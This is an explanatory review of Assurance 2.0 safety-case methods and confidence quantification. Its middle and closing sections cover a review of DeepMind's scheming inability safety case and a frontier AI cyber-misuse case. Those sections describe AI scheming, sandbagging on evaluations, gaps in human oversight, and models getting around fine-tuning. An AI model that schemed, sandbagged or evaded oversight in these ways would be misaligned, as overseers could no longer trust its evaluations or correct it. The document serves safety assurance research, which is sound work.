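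The list of faults has to be complete, because refuting the listed faults does not rule out any that are missing. Bloomfield and colleagues give a general rule for a list of alternatives: the parent claim is true if any item is true, and otherwise unsupported. By that rule, refuting every listed fault leaves "the light is not OK" unsupported rather than false. To show that it is false, the engineer also needs to justify the premise that the light cannot be faulty in any other way. The sideclaim about hazards is the same kind of premise, so arguing by refuting the opposite claim does not avoid the need for one.

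The translation also leaves out part of the SEI's method. The six doubts counted in the keypad example concerned the evidence and the inferences from it, not the markings. In Assurance 2.0, they would be ordinary defeaters attached to the evidence and the reasoning steps. With two of the six open, the claim about the markings would be unsupported, whereas the SEI would report 4|6. A developer halfway through a project may find the SEI's report more informative, while someone deciding whether to approve the device may prefer Assurance 2.0's stricter judgment.

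Bloomfield and Rushby favour positive arguments because they believe that justified confidence in a critical system requires a near-complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. A positive argument can set out this understanding directly, whereas one can refute a list of faults without ever explaining why the system works.

The argument for the negative form is that it counteracts confirmation bias, and BlackBerry QNX's experience with defeaters gives this some support. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the concern about bias and cite a successful use of the negative form on the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Their own method also needs negative reasoning, because refuting a defeater means showing that a claim is false. The positive form seems to record a design better, but people who use it need to search for defeaters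 just as hard as people who use the negative form.

### A review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) describes a review that applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for frontier AI published by Google DeepMind in 2025. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Bloomfield contributed to the review's methodology and writing, so the review is not an independent test of Assurance 2.0.

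As the reviewers describe it, the top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in the given deployment even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had such goals. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, which involves knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
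2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on test tasks.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, because a model that needs two abilities cannot succeed with only one. The reviewers doubt that the model needs both. If either ability alone could be enough in some circumstances, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommend restructuring the argument to do so.

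They also challenge the reason for requiring such a high level of stealth. DeepMind argues that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The case's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

The reviewers' counterexample is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden anything, and the outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Another of their examples, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight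 Capital more than $460 million in 2012, does not meet that threshold.

DeepMind's top claim covers severe harm of any kind, although its paper is about deliberate, covert harm. The reviewers understand that DeepMind worded the claim broadly on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against that assumption. The outage was an accident, which would be a fair defence if the claim covered only deliberate harm. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the outage leaves the claim about stealth unsupported but does not refute it.

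The reviewers then examined the tests and found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness, with moderate support for the narrow claim about the tests and weak support for the broader one.

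Part of the reason is that the tests are less varied than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depend on the model noticing that it must change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could understand its situation and still fail these because it uses tools badly. The tests also mostly examine the model on its own in a single session, whereas a deployed model may have tools, memory and information from earlier work.

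The reviewers developed three counter-cases, each arguing that DeepMind had relied on something without justifying it:

- The evaluations. Besides the narrowness of the tests, DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.
- Human oversight. The case does not specify who would review the model's work or who could intervene, and AI systems differ from employees in speed and scale.
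- Assurance of the product alone. Test results for one version of a model do not show that the company will control later changes or keep its oversight in place.

In the manifesto, a counter-case is an argument that the top claim is false. In these three, the reviewers argue only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur.

The reviewers did not assess overall confidence in the case. Such an assessment is normally most useful once an argument is sound and its developers have dealt with the defeaters, and the reviewers judged that neither was true here. DeepMind had listed several defeaters and said that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind accepted the remaining risks, but they found no estimate of those risks or explanation of why they were acceptable. Without these, nobody could grade the doubts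 as minor or negligible.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They could not tell whether the case had supported the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Some of the missing material, such as a formal hazard analysis, may exist inside the company, but the objections to the published argument, including the CrowdStrike counterexample, do not depend on whether it does.

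Assurance 2.0's contribution is harder to judge. The reviewers credit its structure with helping them find important problems, but they had already listed many of the problems as doubts after first reading the case on their own, before the structured analysis began. They had studied the method the week before, so it may have influenced those lists too. The reviewers with the most experience of AI and safety assurance found the most problems during that first reading.

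## Expressing confidence as a probability

Even when two arguments are sound, a reasonable reader may be more confident in one claim than in the other. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, express this confidence as a subjective probability that the claim is true. They intend it mainly for comparing arguments and deciding how much assurance work a less critical system needs.

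They accept that numbers can mislead as well as help. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

### The weight of evidence

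As with the new model of pump, an assessor may be nearly certain of a claim before seeing any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore begin by asking how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of getting evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it if C is false. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the evidence has no weight. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

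In one example, the claim is that a piece of software is correct and the evidence is that it passes its tests. Correct software passes 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3, which is poor, since a third of faulty systems would pass. Yet software that passes has a 99.49% probability of being correct.

The high figure comes mostly from the example's inputs, which make the software 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tests it. Passing the tests adds only one percentage point, and software that fails them is still 59.21% likely to be correct. An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 75% after the software passed the same tests.

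Bloomfield and Rushby leave it to the assessors of each system to set the minimum weight that evidence must have. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that Bloomfield and Rushby do not set one themselves.

### What a Bayesian network adds

The testing figures come from a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show which statements depend on which, and each statement has a table of probabilities. The network covers the specification, the software, the tests and the test oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is right.

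Developers derive both the software and the oracle from the specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong, and a bad oracle may then pass bad software. An ordinary assurance argument lists the specification, the oracle and the test results as separate supports for the claim, without recording that the software and the oracle both come from the specification. A tool therefore cannot generate a useful network automatically from an argument, because someone has to work out the dependencies.

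Assessors can also use the network to try out changes. If the developers test only when they have high confidence that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes 13.33% of the time instead of 33.07%, and the ratio rises from about 3 to about 7.5. The probability that software that passes is correct rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, so an assessor who looked only at that figure could miss how much better the tests had become.

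Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the network's inputs, and that the relationships matter more than the values. But the conclusion about the tests depends on the values. In their table, incorrect software passes 30% of the time when the oracle is also bad. Recalculating with that entry gives an overall pass rate for incorrect software of about 14%, rather than the published 33.07%, and a ratio of about 7. An entry of about 86% would give the published result.

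### From subclaims to the parent claim

Once assessors have a probability for each claim that rests directly on evidence, they calculate the probabilities of the claims above. Suppose that a parent claim has three subclaims, with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The doubts are then 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Bloomfield and Rushby's report includes these four calculations:

| Method | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
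|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | None about how the subclaims are related |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | The subclaims are independent |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | Each subclaim covers its own share of the possible situations |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 | Each subclaim supports the parent separately, and their doubts are independent |

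The first two methods estimate the probability that all three subclaims are true. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the three doubts, so the probability that all are true is at least 0.55. If the subclaims are independent, that probability is the product of their individual probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two methods but no longer do so for general use. Confidence can only fall as the calculation moves up the argument, and the argument's structure has little effect on the result. A more thorough case therefore tends to score worse, because it contains more claims. With 100 independent items at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 37%, and adding the doubts leaves zero confidence.

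The newer methods start from all the scenarios in which the parent claim could turn out false. Each subclaim rules out some of them, and confidence in the parent depends on how many the subclaims rule out between them. For two subclaims A and B:

confidence in parent = confidence in A + confidence in B − overlap

If A and B are independent, the overlap is the product of their confidences, and the formula simplifies to the product of doubts. If A already rules out everything that B rules out, the parent gets A's value. If A and B deal with entirely separate scenarios, there is no overlap, and the result is an average weighted by the importance of each share.

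Bloomfield and Rushby apply the weighted average to hazards. They assign 60% of the risk to hazard 1 alone, 30% to hazard 2 alone and 10% to everything else. Their confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the sideclaim, which states that the three shares don't overlap and together cover all the risk, gives 89.6%.

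An average suits a system that will face one of several situations, such as an aircraft that will land in either dry or wet weather. It is less suitable for a claim that developers have dealt with every hazard, because a single hazard they haven't dealt with makes that claim false. If the three subclaims in the hazard example are independent, the probability that all are true is 68%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the product and the sum of doubts as extra checks, because they are sensitive to a weak subclaim.

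### When a second line of evidence lowers the result

Engineers often support a claim with two different kinds of evidence, called the legs of the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor is also 90% confident in the sideclaim that the legs are adequately diverse and independent. Multiplying 99.5% by this 90% gives 89.5% confidence in the claim.

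Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. In fact, the combined confidence is lower than the confidence from either leg alone. The assessor could gain more than five points by dropping the static analysis.

The multiplication causes this, because it sets confidence in the claim to zero when the sideclaim is false. But if the legs are not independent, they overlap, and Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for complete overlap still gives 95% confidence. Weighting 99.5% by 0.9 and 95% by 0.1 gives about 99%. The 89.5% figure is defensible as a lower bound, but it is a poor estimate. Multiplying makes more sense when the sideclaim is that a hazard list is complete, since a missing hazard can make the system unsafe.

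Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) argue in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that a failed sideclaim should leave the parent claim uncertain, not false. They mention a formula that assigns a probability of 0.5 in that case, which would give 94.6% here, but they advise against it because the result would look more precise than the assessor's knowledge can support. They prefer to label each claim true, false or uncertain.

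A second leg can also lower confidence for a good reason. In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to study arguments with two legs. Goodenough and colleagues report the study's finding that the second leg need not add confidence and can in theory reduce it, for example by casting doubt on part of the first. If static analysis finds no unreachable code but reveals a module that the testers wrongly thought they had covered, the assessor should trust the tests less. A Bayesian network can include this dependency, but with the formulas for overlapping legs the assessor has to lower the figure for testing by hand.

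### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 earlier methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples, then changed a few inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. All nine methods they could test this way gave implausible results. The other three had no usable worked example.

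One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues that scores how sufficient the evidence is, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway suppose that, for a system with 21 hazards, somebody entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so the proof about one hazard is worthless. The score for that hazard's evidence falls from 0.8 to 0.05. But because the evidence about the other 20 hazards is still good, the score for the whole argument falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, which hides the lack of evidence about this one.

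In another example, Graydon and Holloway use a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues and vary the confidence that a hazard list is complete. Reducing this confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers confidence that the system is safe only from 89.996% to 86.404%. This happens because a table in the network makes the argument's premises at least 80% likely to be adequate even if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had themselves called the table "very arbitrary", so the example is stronger evidence against this network than against Bayesian reasoning.

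Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject both arguments as unsound before any calculation, because no assessor could accept a worthless proof or a hazard list in which they had almost no confidence. (They give the lowest confidence in the list as 0.01% instead of 0.1%, which doesn't affect the point.) For lists that pass, they multiply by confidence in the list, so the result changes with that confidence, as it should. Confidence in safety is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%.

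The reply works for extreme cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much confidence a claim needs to pass. Their hazard example suggests that 85% is enough. Elsewhere they calculate with subclaims at 48% and 56%, taken from Barrett and colleagues' study, without objecting that the 48% subclaim should have failed because it is more likely false than true. Even with a threshold for individual claims, small doubts could add up. If twenty independent subclaims each passed at 95%, the chance that all were true would be 36%.

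A sensible threshold would depend on the cost of being wrong, for which Bloomfield and Rushby do offer a formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is incorrect. Suppose R₁ is a one-in-a-million chance of an accident and R₂ is one in a hundred. With 99% confidence, the overall risk is about one in ten thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

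Graydon and Holloway also object that results can depend on how analysts divide up the subclaims. If two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, their average is 72.5%. If analysts split the first into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since dividing a test campaign into ten would leave less confidence in each part. Their weighted formula answers the objection better, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the original subclaim. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and they were all equal in the examples that Graydon and Holloway found for arguments over hazards.

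A method could handle these counterexamples and still give untrustworthy answers. Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different assessors get similar results from the same argument, and that low confidence is associated with more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains no such study of the new formulas.

### Dempster-Shafer methods

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is strong on both sides or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases. An assessor divides a total of 1 among belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and an uncommitted remainder. Strong but balanced evidence might give 0.5 to each side and leave nothing uncommitted, while complete ignorance leaves the whole amount uncommitted. The claim's plausibility is 1 minus the belief that it is false.

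The method by Ayoub and colleagues can combine two items of evidence. Suppose a fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures could cause an accident, is rated 0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.2 uncertain, and test results are rated 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The combinations in which both items favour the claim, or one does and the other is uncertain, add up to 0.66. The combinations in which they conflict add up to 0.19. The method discards the conflicting part and divides the 0.66 by the remaining 0.81, which gives 0.815 for sufficient. A safety reviewer might well want to investigate the conflict instead of discarding it.

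Barrett and colleagues see advantages in this flexibility, including being able to represent complementary or redundant evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods could be suitable for judging evidence, but not the reasoning above it. They object that the methods are meant to judge soundness, objections and strength all at once, and that researchers have proposed many rival rules for combining beliefs without settling on one.

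This is persuasive to someone who already accepts the separate stages of Assurance 2.0, but it does not resolve the original complaint about probabilities. An assessor who reports 50% after checking for soundness still has not said how much of the doubt comes from ignorance. Hafver and colleagues' "uncertain" label keeps that information but gives no way to compare two uncertain claims.

### A frontier AI argument about cyber misuse

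Barrett and colleagues applied the older Assurance 2.0 formulas to part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. One part of the argument concerns new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. It claims that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, in three steps:

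1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The researchers assumed probabilities for illustration, which put confidence in the three steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of about 22%. The doubts in the three steps add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives an overall confidence of zero.

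Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. This part of the argument has seven components that need a probability: the evidence for each step, a sideclaim for each step, and a sideclaim that the steps follow one another without delay. If all seven are equally certain, each needs 99.3%, whether the calculation multiplies the probabilities or adds the doubts. They doubt that anyone could reach that level for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still.

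The newer formulas leave both results unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the three steps and concluded that the probabilities should be multiplied, because each step depends on the ones before it. The product is the probability of detection, times the probability of an update *given* detection, times the probability of removal given both. They read the original estimates as already conditional in this way, so the answer is still about 22%. This is the probability of meeting all three deadlines. The seven-day claim could still be true if a quick update made up for slow detection, so confidence in it should be somewhat higher.

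Barrett and colleagues suggest that monitoring might draw on both dark-web chat groups and reports shared by companies' security teams. If the two sources were independent and each had the 60% probability assumed for the monitoring evidence, the product of doubts would raise that figure to 84%. With everything else unchanged, confidence in the three steps would rise from 22% to about 30%. Confidence also need not always fall as a case grows, because a weighted average is never lower than its weakest part.

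All of these calculations need initial probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi procedure, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough to each other. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended, the procedure's estimates were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters.

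The researchers asked it how likely eight defeaters of the wider cyber-misuse case were to be sustained, but did not use it for the three response steps. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers.

Repeatability is useful, but it is weak evidence of accuracy when all the experts are copies of one model and share its mistakes. The procedure also gives more weight to experts whose answers change little between rounds, even if those answers are consistently wrong. Researchers can eventually check estimates for forecasting questions against a known answer, but there may never be one for a defeater such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure".
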